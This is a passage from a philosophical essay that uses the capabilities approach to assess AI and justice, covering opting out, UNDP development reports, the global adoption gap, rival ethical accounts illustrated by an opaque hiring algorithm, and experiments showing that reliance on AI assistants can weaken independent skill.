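A capability is an opportunity that a person may decline, so Buccella holds that a just society must also protect people who want to opt out. She imagines a patient from an ethnic minority whose doctor recommends a therapy because an AI system found it very effective. The medical data behind the recommendation may reflect old biases. To decide freely whether to trust the recommendation, the patient must be able to find out whom the data covers and what algorithmic bias is. Few patients could do this alone, so Buccella wants a public authority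 with the knowledge and tools to keep refusal a real option.

Buccella concludes that people need access to AI even to opt out of it. Her example supports intellectual access better than practical access, because a patient should understand an operation before refusing it but doesn't need a scalpel to do so. In her later essay, she accepts that opting out may sometimes mean resisting AI altogether. She suggests that members of groups affected by algorithmic bias should be able to appeal decisions made with AI, or veto the use of AI in those decisions.

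The bicycle city shows how hard this freedom is to protect. Buccella would make sure that nobody punishes or discriminates against people who don't want to cycle. But without other transport, such as a bus, a woman who declines a bicycle still can't get to work. Likewise, refusing AI is a real option only if the person has another way to stay above the threshold for each central capability.

Public offices could fairly easily keep clerks who have the authority to decide cases, and make sure that applicants who choose a clerk don't wait months longer than those who use the software. But an office could come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *Seeing Around the Bend*, AI often enters institutions through procurement and vendors' tools before the systems needed to govern it are fully in place.

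Schools are a harder case because Nussbaum supports compulsory schooling, so a pupil cannot leave to avoid an assignment that assumes pupils will use a chatbot. Her teacher could set her a different assignment, but that helps little if examiners reward the polished work her classmates produce with AI. This disadvantage would be a problem regardless of how AI affected pupils' learning.

People who refuse to use AI at work can earn less even if their employer is fair. If two translators are equally skilled but the one who uses AI finishes twice as many pages, an employer who pays by the page will pay her twice as much, without any prejudice against the other. A government can make holidays compulsory, but it could hardly forbid employers to value output. It could more easily give job applicants the right to have a person read their applications. The law can therefore protect people from being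 judged by AI more easily than it can protect the earnings of those who won't use it.

Not every refusal of AI should count equally. Buccella says she does not put individual freedom above all other values, and distinguishes declining a bicycle from declining a face mask in a pandemic. A patient may refuse an AI system's reading of her own scan, but if a radiologist ignored software that reliably found tumours she had missed, her patients would bear the consequences.

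### The Human Development Report 2025

Buccella takes AI's spread through society largely as given and asks what justice then requires. In its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, UNDP puts more emphasis on what people can still decide. It rejects predictions that treat AI's effects as inevitable and asks which choices would make AI work for people. It follows Sen in defining the goal of human development as living lives that people value and have reason to value.

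For the report, UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The countries, which include China, India, Nigeria, Fiji and the United States, are home to 63% of the world's population. According to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), interviewers reached about 1,000 people in each country, by telephone everywhere except Germany and the United States, where they used web panels. The table shows the average share of people who had used AI for education, health or work in the past month, and the share who expected to within a year. It groups countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income.

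| HDI group | Had used AI in the past month | Expected to use it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 14.4% | 66.1% |
| High | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Very high | 19.0% | 45.9% |

Across all countries, 61% of respondents expected AI to augment their work and 51% expected it to automate some of it. Only 13% thought it could lead to job losses, according to a summary by the IISD, a research institute that follows development policy. Older people were more likely than younger ones to expect AI to reduce their control over their lives.

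These answers show that people in poorer countries want or expect to use AI, but not that they will be able to. Someone who plans to ask a chatbot for medical advice may be enthusiastic about the technology or may just live far from a doctor. A telephone survey also misses people without a telephone, who are probably among the least likely to have access to AI.

UNDP recommends action in three areas. The first is a "complementarity economy", in which AI helps workers do more instead of replacing them. Governments would encourage this through fiscal policy and talks between employers and workers, and would support people who lose their jobs. The second is "innovation with intent", for which UNDP wants incentives that make socially useful research profitable and new benchmarks that measure what an AI model contributes to human development. The third is investment in "capabilities that count",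 for example by using AI to tailor teaching and extend health care while attending to bias, privacy and cost.

The next edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), was published on 1 December and is about people and nature. Neither its official summary nor the press release announces any change to the agenda's three areas. The report does give a bleaker picture of global development, with the HDI rising by only 0.001 in 2025, about a fifth of its usual annual increase before 2020.

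Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, objects to the "we" who make the choices in the 2025 report. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his argument that a worker dismissed by an algorithm has no share in the decision to use it. UNDP acknowledges that only a few people have power over AI, and that users must often accept a company's terms or stay off its platform. But its three areas are addressed mainly to policymakers, and they give that worker no right to refuse or appeal. Buccella's proposal would give her such a right only if she belongs to a group affected by bias.

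### Who uses AI and who does not

The newest worldwide figures come from Microsoft, which tracks generative AI use in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap is widening, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States.

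AI use is also uneven within rich countries. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, reports that in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as firms overall. Young people also use it much more than older people.

These figures count users, so they measure a functioning. Two-thirds of working-age Americans did not use generative AI, but some of them had surely tried it and lost interest. Buccella's argument gives no reason to increase use for its own sake. The gap between North and South is more worrying, because lack of electricity, internet access or money is more likely to explain much of it than a difference in taste. Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* describes a UN report that compares the danger of a widening gap to the "Great Divergence",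 in which industrialising Western countries pulled far ahead of much of the world.

Evidence also suggests that AI is reaching poorer countries unusually quickly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. However, middle-income countries are not the poorest, and traffic figures do not measure what people could do with the answers they received.

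### Access without the means to use it

A computer and an internet connection may do little for someone who can't read, or whose electricity fails every evening. Facts about bicycles also wouldn't teach someone to ride one. Grigera makes a similar point about UNDP's hope that AI can bring cancer screening to low-income countries, where clinics first need scanners, maintenance and staff trained to take a usable image. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* likewise finds that weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions limit AI use across regions.

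Buccella can reply that she calls access necessary for justice and never claims it is sufficient. This answers the objection logically, but a health minister with a limited budget must still decide what to buy first. If clinics have no scanners, spending the money on diagnostic software would not help their patients. Buccella could instead define access broadly enough to include the scanner, the electricity and the staff. Her conclusion would then be easier to defend, but most of the duty would concern things other than AI.

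The World Bank's more practical reply is what it calls "small AI", inexpensive tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. A farmer could receive an AI-generated weather forecast this way without owning a computer. She would need fewer conversion factors, but she would still have to be able to act on the forecast, for instance by buying seed in time.

### Dependence on a few companies

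If governments owe their citizens access to AI, most governments will have to buy it from someone else. King's Global Affairs, citing figures from UNDP's report, says that one company makes 92% of the chips that train AI and three providers hold 67% of cloud computing. Grigera fears that hopeful talk of choice could steer public and development money to the companies that narrow everyone else's options.

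A country whose schools all rely on one foreign company's tutoring software would have a problem of capability security, because the company could raise its prices or end the service. The country would be as exposed as Vasanti was while she depended on her brothers.

The World Bank accepts that this concentration creates a risk of dependence, but adds that countries can also benefit because they can adapt existing models without spending billions to build their own. It recommends that countries first adopt available tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and build the skills and infrastructure to do more. It also recommends that national systems work with several providers. UNDP similarly argues that agency requires enough domestic ability to make choices, not full technological self-sufficiency.

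That is a reasonable standard, since few countries make all their own medicines either. But having alternative suppliers is not enough if moving pupils' records and retraining teachers would take years. Before a government promises AI tutoring to every child, it should know how to continue lessons if its supplier left. In some schools, this may mean keeping enough teachers.

### Supplying the tool or changing the standard

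Even if people have come to need AI for some capability, it doesn't follow that a government must supply AI. It could instead remove the need for it. In a city built around cars, a person without one may be unable to reach a job or a doctor. Few people would conclude that justice requires a free car for everyone, because buses and nearer clinics would also restore her opportunities, and would help people who cannot drive. Buccella argues that a changed standard creates a duty to supply the tool, but does not rule out this alternative.

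Her best reply is that some standards have risen because people can now do something worthwhile that they couldn't do before. If software lets doctors catch a cancer early enough to cure it, a government that kept the software out would protect nobody's freedom, and patients would die of a disease that doctors elsewhere could treat. The same is true of speech-to-text software for a deaf employee.

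Other standards rise only because people are competing. Suppose job applicants start using AI to write longer and more polished cover letters, and employers come to expect them. Giving AI to the remaining applicants would let them catch up, but it would not create more jobs, and anyone who preferred to write her own letter would be worse off. Employers could instead ask for a short form or hold interviews, and resisting the new standard in this way would protect more freedom than giving applicants AI.

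Many cases are mixed, and an applicant who needs work this month may need AI before employers reform. A public library could offer it to her for free while the government works on the hiring rules, as long as the library also keeps a librarian to help people who would rather write their own letters.

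## Rival accounts: preferences, principles, fair shares and inviolable dignity

An employer who gives up on cover letters may let software rank the applicants. Suppose a national retailer receives 5,000 applications for 50 management traineeships and hires the 50 people its AI system ranks highest. The system is accurate, as the company found in a trial where it hired people from every part of the ranking and those near the top did much better at the job. But it gives no reasons for its rankings. Nadia, a shop assistant who applied, learns only that she was rejected, and the recruiters could not tell her why if she asked.

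Someone using the capabilities approach would ask how this affects what Nadia is really able to do and be. Other accounts start from what people want, general principles, fair shares, or a status that forbids certain treatment, and defenders of each object to the capabilities approach.

### What people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, so it has a reason to ask people, but it learns mainly from what they do. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) contrasts this with the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which designers can rarely specify completely and correctly.

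The preference-based account respects people's own judgement. Nussbaum puts play and affiliation on everyone's list in advance, whereas a preference-based system would serve someone who cares for neither by their own preferences. Nussbaum can reply that a capability is only an option, which the person may decline. But providing options costs money, and a critic may fairly ask why a government should spend it on something few people want.

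Preferences also suit computers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out the formula that researchers most often use to infer them:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

The probability that someone chooses *c* rises with the value she can expect from it, E[*U*(*c*)]. *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option, and when it is zero she chooses at random. If *β* is 1 and Nadia values one job advert a single unit more than another, she will click on it 73% of the time, or 88% if the gap is two units. A job site can therefore infer her values from her clicks.

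Inferring preferences from choices can go wrong because choices also reflect expectations. Suppose Nadia values a management job at 10 and a shop job at 3, but thinks she has a 10% chance of getting the management job and an 80% chance of getting the shop job. The expected values are 1 and 2.4, so she applies to the shop. A system that ignored her expectations would conclude that she likes shop work better. A model that accounted for them could correct this mistake.

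No such correction is available once Nadia's preference has adapted. After years of rejections, she may stop wanting to be a manager. A model that infers she prefers shop work would then be right, and a site that serves this preference would show her only shop jobs. Judged by preference satisfaction, nothing would have gone wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that, by this standard, a system that respects people's agency scores no better than one that shapes what they come to want.

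Defenders of preferences usually answer that only informed preferences should count. This works well if Nadia doesn't know that the retailer trains people without degrees, but less well if she knows all the facts and has lost interest. Experience shapes every wish, and a child of musicians who wants to play the violin has also adapted to her surroundings. Saying that rejection distorted Nadia's wishes but encouragement formed the violinist's requires a view about which opportunities people ought to have, which Nussbaum's list supplies. Officials might also be tempted to use the list to dismiss any inconvenient wish as adaptive. The best protection against this is Nussbaum's own rule about choice, under which the site should show Nadia the management jobs and let her ignore them.

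In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas raises several objections to maximising preferences, including that preferences can adapt to oppression. He suspects that maximising preferences is close to the default outlook among leading figures in AI, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical one. Tasioulas also objects to adding preferences up, because if enough Roman spectators enjoy watching lions eat Christians, their enjoyment could outweigh the Christians' wish to live. Russell can answer some criticisms by saying that people also want to stay independent, so a machine that served them well would sometimes leave them to do things themselves, such as tying their shoelaces, but this protects their independence only as long as they care about it.

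Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics with three commitments. One is to recognise many values, which do not always share a common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, yet there need not be one profession that is best for her. Likewise, if one of the retailer's candidates is calmer with staff and another is better with budgets, neither may be the better manager, but a ranking has to put one first. Tasioulas therefore warns that reasonable disagreement may explain some of the variation between human judges or employers that reformers want algorithms to remove as "noise".

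Tasioulas also cares about procedures as well as outcomes. In a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters. But having a robot judge sentence a defendant would lose something even if the robot were less biased than a human, because a judge who shares in human solidarity and can answer for the decision treats the defendant as a fellow citizen. Hiring seems to lie between the two. Tasioulas asks whether ranking résumés automatically is disrespectful to applicants in general, but does not answer the question.

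Finally, he is committed to participation. He thinks a good life consists of successfully engaging in worthwhile pursuits, so a government could not give people good lives by putting a happiness drug in the water, even if it made them content. He therefore doubts that a basic income would make up for large-scale job losses unless people found other activities as fulfilling as work. His view is close to Nussbaum's, but he places the engagement itself at the centre of well-being, whereas she asks governments to secure only the opportunity for it.

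### Principles and metrics

Many companies and regulators prefer principlism, an approach from medical ethics that uses a short list of principles, such as respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, and being fair and transparent. People who disagree about philosophy can often agree on such a list, and lawmakers can write it into rules. Fairness metrics turn one of the principles into numbers that an outsider can check. A defender of these metrics could argue that a contract with a software supplier can limit the difference between two groups' success rates, but can't specify "an ample threshold of practical reason."

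Ratti and Graves accept that principles have been useful in shaping regulation, but argue that they give too little guidance to the people who build the software. For example, the retailer's engineers might think they had met the principle of explainability by publishing a list of the ranking's 200 variables, while an outside auditor might think the same principle called for a letter that Nadia could understand.

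Ratti and Graves admit that they may seem to have replaced one vague framework with an equally vague one that has "a much heavier theoretical background". They answer that conversion factors make their framework concrete. An auditor can ask whether applicants need a quiet room and a fast connection to complete the retailer's online test, and who has neither. These questions are more useful to an engineer than the instruction "be fair". But a principlist could ask them in the name of fairness too, so the advantage comes more from the questions than from the theory behind them.

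A different weakness of fairness metrics is that several attractive ones cannot all hold at once. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the retailer in one town, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would do the job well. The system makes some mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
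| Share of suitable people selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable people selected | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% |

A suitable applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group, and 80% of the people selected from each group are suitable. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely as one from group B to get a job she cannot do well. The company could remove that difference by selecting 16 unsuitable people from group B instead of 4, but then only half of its selections from group B would be suitable.

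Better programming cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect, because when an imperfect system judges groups with different proportions of suitable people, at least one of the three rates about suitability will differ between the groups. Ratti and Graves cite a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that some fairness measures are incompatible. Even a perfect system would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so it would fail a test of equal selection.

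Choosing a metric therefore requires a view about the purpose of fairness in hiring. A suitable applicant has most reason to care about her chance of selection, while the employer cares about how many of the people it selects are suitable. None of the metrics explains why group B has fewer suitable applicants. If its members went to worse schools, a reader of the table could mistake the result of an injustice for a difference in talent. Defenders can reply that a metric is meant to flag possible unfairness, not to provide a theory of justice. That is a good reason for anyone auditing capabilities to use metrics too, since a large gap between groups shows where to look for an obstacle.

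### Fair shares and fair institutions

John Rawls thought that justice concerns how a society's main institutions, which he called the basic structure, distribute "primary goods". These goods include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. To find fair principles for the basic structure, he imagined people choosing them without knowing what position they would occupy in society.

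Rawls said little about technology. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles now apply to AI systems that help decide who gets bail, welfare, a loan or a job. He gives two reasons. Such systems deeply affect people's prospects in life, and algorithms now influence the way many separate decisions combine, which can produce inequalities that nobody chose. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A credit-scoring system that labels someone a risk raises the price of her loan and so makes her more likely to default, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge does not change it.

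Rawls held that the reasons behind major institutions should withstand public scrutiny, and Gabriel thinks that opaque hiring algorithms conflict with this condition. Saving money on recruitment would not be enough to justify the retailer's system, because a purely private goal gives Nadia no reason to accept it. Those who build and use the system should also test it beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. Citizens' basic liberties may now include protection from invasive surveillance, which would limit what the retailer could learn about her through the system.

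Fair equality of opportunity requires more than removing bias at the moment of decision, because people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. If poor schools explain the small number of suitable applicants in group B, an accurate ranking passes that disadvantage on. Rawls's difference principle adds that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Gabriel takes this to mean that an AI system in a key institution should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could. Compensating them afterwards is not enough, because money does not restore self-respect.

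The reach of these requirements is less clear. A hiring platform used by half the country's employers plainly affects people's life prospects, but a village bakery using the same software to choose a Saturday assistant does not. Gabriel finds the case for extending the principles to all AI systems inconclusive, although he thinks any public use of AI must at least be compatible with just institutions.

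Rawlsians object that capabilities are too hard to measure. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Alan Lundgard, 2020) explains the dispute as a tension between wanting a measure of justice to be sensitive to people's differing circumstances and wanting it to be public, so that anyone can understand and verify it. Income is a public measure because it is easy to see who has more. It is much harder to say whether a healthy person without friends is worse off than a sick person with many. Measuring capabilities can also be intrusive. To assess Nadia's capabilities fully, the retailer might have to learn about her health and her child care, which an employer has no business knowing.

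Lundgard uses hiring to show what an insensitive measure misses. Suppose a job platform distributes application tests fairly, sending extra ones to groups that employers have discriminated against. A blind applicant receives her share, but the test does not work with her screen reader, which turns text into speech. The number of tests sent does not measure whether she can complete one, and sending her more would not help.

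In his other case, researchers applied the difference principle to software that predicts the next word of a text message. They treated accuracy as the good to distribute and raised it for African-American English. Some speakers might welcome this, but others might feel stereotyped by the suggestions. The researchers tested the system on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to act as speakers of African-American English, and did not record whether the workers actually spoke it.

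Lundgard acknowledges that these cases do not refute Rawls. Rawls put liberty and fair opportunity before the difference principle, and his primary goods include far more than the accuracy of a program. The test that blind applicants cannot take would be unfair under Gabriel's version of fair opportunity. The two sides still differ over remedies. Some Rawlsians would compensate disabled people with additional resources, but Lundgard points out that extra money may not overcome an employer's refusal to adapt a workplace, and that giving it may suggest disabled people are to be pitied.

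To make capabilities more public, Lundgard adapts a procedure in which the people affected choose the relevant capabilities and indicators for each. They may then convert the indicators to scores between 0 and 1, combine them, and redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline. But an average could hide that an applicant has no way to appeal, just as it hid Ana's loss in the meal programme, so setting a minimum for each indicator would be better.

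Auditors can also avoid part of the privacy problem by examining the platform instead of the applicants. For example, they can check whether a test works with a screen reader without asking which applicants are blind.

### Dignity as a status

Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity and cannot be replaced in this way. He concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. An employer may use applicants as a means of filling its vacancies, as long as it also treats them as people who have their own purposes and can understand what they are agreeing to.

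Kantians suspect that a theory focused on people's options will permit some wrongs. Suppose the retailer secretly uses its system to read applicants' private messages and learns that Nadia would make an excellent manager. She gets the job, a higher income and more control over her life. A Kantian would say that the company has still wronged her, because she could not agree to something she did not know about. Nussbaum can also condemn the spying, because freedom from unwarranted search is on her list of central capabilities and a higher income cannot make up for losing that freedom.

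A small lie is harder for her account to explain. Suppose the retailer tells every applicant that a person has read their form, when nobody has. This does not obviously push anyone below the threshold of a central capability, but it is still disrespectful, and a Kantian can explain why more directly.

Kantian dignity, however, gives less guidance about what to provide. In a town with no jobs, Nadia may have no work even if employers deceive nobody. Kant recognised a duty to help others but left people considerable latitude in how to fulfil it, whereas Nussbaum specifies what governments owe. Kant also tied dignity to rational nature, which makes it hard to explain why people with severe cognitive disabilities have equal standing.

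Catholic teaching avoids that difficulty by holding that every human being has dignity because God created each person in his image. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) applies this tradition to "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the conditions of industrial workers. Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because AI is bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

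*Rerum Novarum* holds that people may not waive their own dignity. Leo XIII wrote that no one may violate human dignity with impunity, and that a worker has no right to consent to treatment that defeats the purpose of his existence. If he accepts too low a wage because he has no alternative, his agreement does not make it just. By the same reasoning, an applicant who needs work does not make a secret ranking acceptable by ticking a box to agree to it. Nussbaum might agree in this case because the applicant's alternatives are so poor. But she would let people with good alternatives choose a life of following orders, while Catholic teaching sets firmer limits on what a person may agree to.

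Catholic critics of the capabilities approach object that any account that bases worth on human powers will leave someone out. Nussbaum's account excludes people in a persistent vegetative state. This is a serious objection. To include them, she would need to explain their dignity by something other than the capacities they have.

Tasioulas thinks that invoking a divine being to explain human worth leads into "obvious metaphysical and ethical quagmires", and asks whether that worth has a basis in nature. A government whose citizens hold many faiths also cannot expect all of them to accept a theological reason, though they may agree on much of what that reason is used to protect.

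### What Nadia could demand

| Account | Objection to ranking her without reasons | What would meet the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | People want reasons more than they want the benefits of the system | Evidence that they do not |
| Principles and metrics | It breaks a principle of transparency, though it may pass the chosen fairness metrics | An explanation that meets an agreed standard |
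| Fair institutions | It shapes people's prospects without public justification | A public rationale, prior testing and fair opportunity |
| Dignity as a status | It passes judgement on her and gives her no chance to answer | Honest reasons and a person who will listen |
| Capabilities | It leaves her less able to plan her life or find work | Advice she can use, a way to contest the result, and other routes into work |

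Human recruiters often give no reasons either, so part of the objection applies to ordinary hiring. Lundgard answers that people are fallible too, but an applicant can at least question them and influence their decisions. He adds that an applicant who does not know why she was rejected will struggle to prepare for her next application, which limits her practical reason, and that being unable to contest the decision limits her control over her environment.

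All five accounts can support giving Nadia an explanation, but the explanations differ. Suppose she ranked low mainly because people who live more than an hour away tend to leave. For Gabriel's purposes, the retailer should publish that it considers travel time and defend doing so. A Kantian would want to give Nadia the chance to reply that she has made the same journey for nine years. Neither explanation helps her much if she cannot move house. Telling her that a bookkeeping certificate would raise her score might be more useful, but a company that told her only this would be hiding its main reason for ranking her low.

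The accounts disagree more if Nadia no longer expects reasons and does not miss them. Her own preferences then give no grounds for objection, but the other four accounts still do. If she has three better offers, her capabilities complaint is weak, because she can plan her life and find work without the retailer. The Kantian and Rawlsian objections remain, since neither depends on how well she is doing.

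Now suppose that ten employers each have a 30% chance of offering her an interview. If they judge independently, she has a 97% chance of at least one interview. If all ten buy the same system and get the same answer from it, her chance falls to 30%. No single employer has become less accurate or treated her worse, so each firm's own fairness metric may not change, and a Kantian who examines each firm's conduct may find no new wrong. Anyone who asks what jobs are open to her can easily see the loss, as can anyone who shares Gabriel's concern with how separate decisions add up.

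Finally, giving reasons may make selection less accurate. An explainable system might find 45 good trainees for the 50 places, while the opaque one finds 48. Someone who maximises preferences would weigh those three trainees against the applicants' wish for an explanation. Gabriel and the Kantian would say the retailer owes them one. On the capabilities approach, much depends on whether the suitable people who lose their places have other decent work available. For a retailer, it seems reasonable to accept the loss so that thousands of applicants get an answer. A hospital choosing surgeons would have a harder decision, because its mistakes would harm patients.

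## Practical reason: whether an ability that depends on AI is one's own

Surgeons may become less skilled if software takes over part of their work. Their patients could still get better care, because surgeon and software together detect more than the surgeon did alone. Some people stress that the surgeon can now do more, so her combined capability has grown. Others worry that her own skill and judgement, which are internal capabilities, will shrink from lack of use, and that she will be worse off than before if the software goes away.

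Many people report that AI lets them do more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, in which 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. The survey relied on the developers' own accounts and did not test what they could do without AI.

An AI assistant can expand what a person is able to do while weakening his own skills. Suppose Karim, who owns a café, used to do his accounts late at night and twice almost went bankrupt. An AI assistant now keeps the accounts, writes to his suppliers and warns him when money will run short. He is better able to keep the café going but worse at bookkeeping. For Nussbaum, a combined capability always includes an internal one, meaning the person's own developed abilities, so the assistant cannot supply all of it. Karim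 must at least be able to say what he wants and notice when the assistant makes a mistake. It is harder to say how much of his bookkeeping skill he also needs to keep.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question whether Karim has lost anything. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. He and Inga each want to see an exhibition. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook, and both go there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On that view, Karim's bookkeeping is still his even though it has moved out of his head.

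Clark applies the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, so relying on AI is not in itself a loss, although they have to learn when to trust it. He points out that human Go players made more novel moves after programs had surpassed them. The example supports his view well because professionals play matches without a program's help.

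Otto trusts his notebook automatically, which is reasonable because he wrote the entries himself and believed them at the time. Karim's assistant, however, composes new answers that he has never considered. If he trusts those automatically, he is treating somebody else's product as his own memory. The comparison with Otto works for the list of suppliers Karim dictated last year, but not for advice on whether to sell the café.

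Nussbaum doesn't have to settle where minds end, because a combined capability already includes outside conditions. Karim's ability can matter even if it isn't in his head, but he must be able to rely on it and check it, and it must serve his own plans. Reliability matters even more if the extended mind thesis is right. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who steals it takes part of his mind as well as his property, and a company that changes an assistant overnight may be altering its customers' minds.

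Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that people without AI glasses will probably be at a cognitive disadvantage, much as he would be without his contact lenses. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, Boyd asks whether taking off the glasses would be like taking out corrective lenses. One difference is that lenses do not choose what their wearer looks at. Another is that wearing lenses does not weaken the eyes, whereas someone whose AI glasses supply every answer may get less practice in finding answers.

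The comparison with lenses suits many disabled people better, because the tool replaces something they could not do anyway. In a case reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues implanted electrodes in the brain of a man whom motor neurone disease had left barely able to speak intelligibly. Software decoded the words he was trying to say from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 97.5% accuracy over more than eight months. This was one patient, but his combined capability clearly grew. The device did not take the place of any practice that would have restored his speech, so the danger for him is losing the device.

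### Forgetting arithmetic and giving up a plan

A person could forget how to do long division and still have practical reason, the ability to form and revise a plan for their life. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that losing a skill is not always disempowering. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less in charge of their life.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a way to draw the line by breaking agency down into capacities such as having goals, making decisions, planning and learning from results. Current AI agents mostly get their final goals from people, as a driverless taxi gets its destination from the passenger, and work out the steps themselves. People also form and revise their final goals. If Karim decides to keep the café until his daughter finishes university and lets the assistant work out how, he has set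 the goal himself, like the passenger. If he asks whether to sell, accepts the answer and could not say why, he has let the assistant choose the goal too.

Planning draws on ordinary skills, so the line between the two is not always clear. If Karim cannot follow his accounts at all, he cannot judge whether selling would pay for his retirement. A skill matters to practical reason when a person needs it to understand their options or carry out a long plan. Reading with understanding and persisting with something difficult are more likely to meet that test than long division.

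### Performance after the help is gone

Taking the AI away is the most direct way to find out what someone can do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the pupils then practised it with their books and notes. Some classes had no other help, some also had an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, and the rest had a version of it that gave hints and withheld the answer. Everyone then took an exam without help.

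Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. The exam gap was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, considers two explanations for the pupils' lower exam scores. The ordinary chatbot might have misled them, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but their losses were not clearly larger on problems like those it tended to get wrong. It is more likely that they relied on it for answers and missed the practice, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" They did not think they had learned less than the other pupils. Because they were still acquiring the skill, the experiment shows how AI can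 keep an internal capability from forming, not how it can erode an existing one.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among American adults. In three randomised experiments totalling 1,222 people, some participants practised with GPT-5 and others without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

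| Task | People analysed | Solved: had used AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who passed with the assistant's help. When they instead screened people with a separate test beforehand, the gap in solve rates fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skip rates could have been due to chance.

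In the second experiment, results also varied with how people used the assistant. Of those who had it, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. These groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have differed in other ways.

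The skipped problems matter more for practical reason than the wrong answers do, because anyone who plans a life has to keep going when it gets difficult. Still, skipping a fraction problem in a paid online task is very different from abandoning a plan one cares about. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect persisted the next day.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports milder effects from a later experiment. In it, 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy help from a simulated AI that was always right. Afterwards, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help and 87 for those who had been offered it at a higher price. The time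 people spent working alone on each puzzle predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked for help did not, once the analysis accounted for that time and their initial ability.

### Programmers and endoscopists

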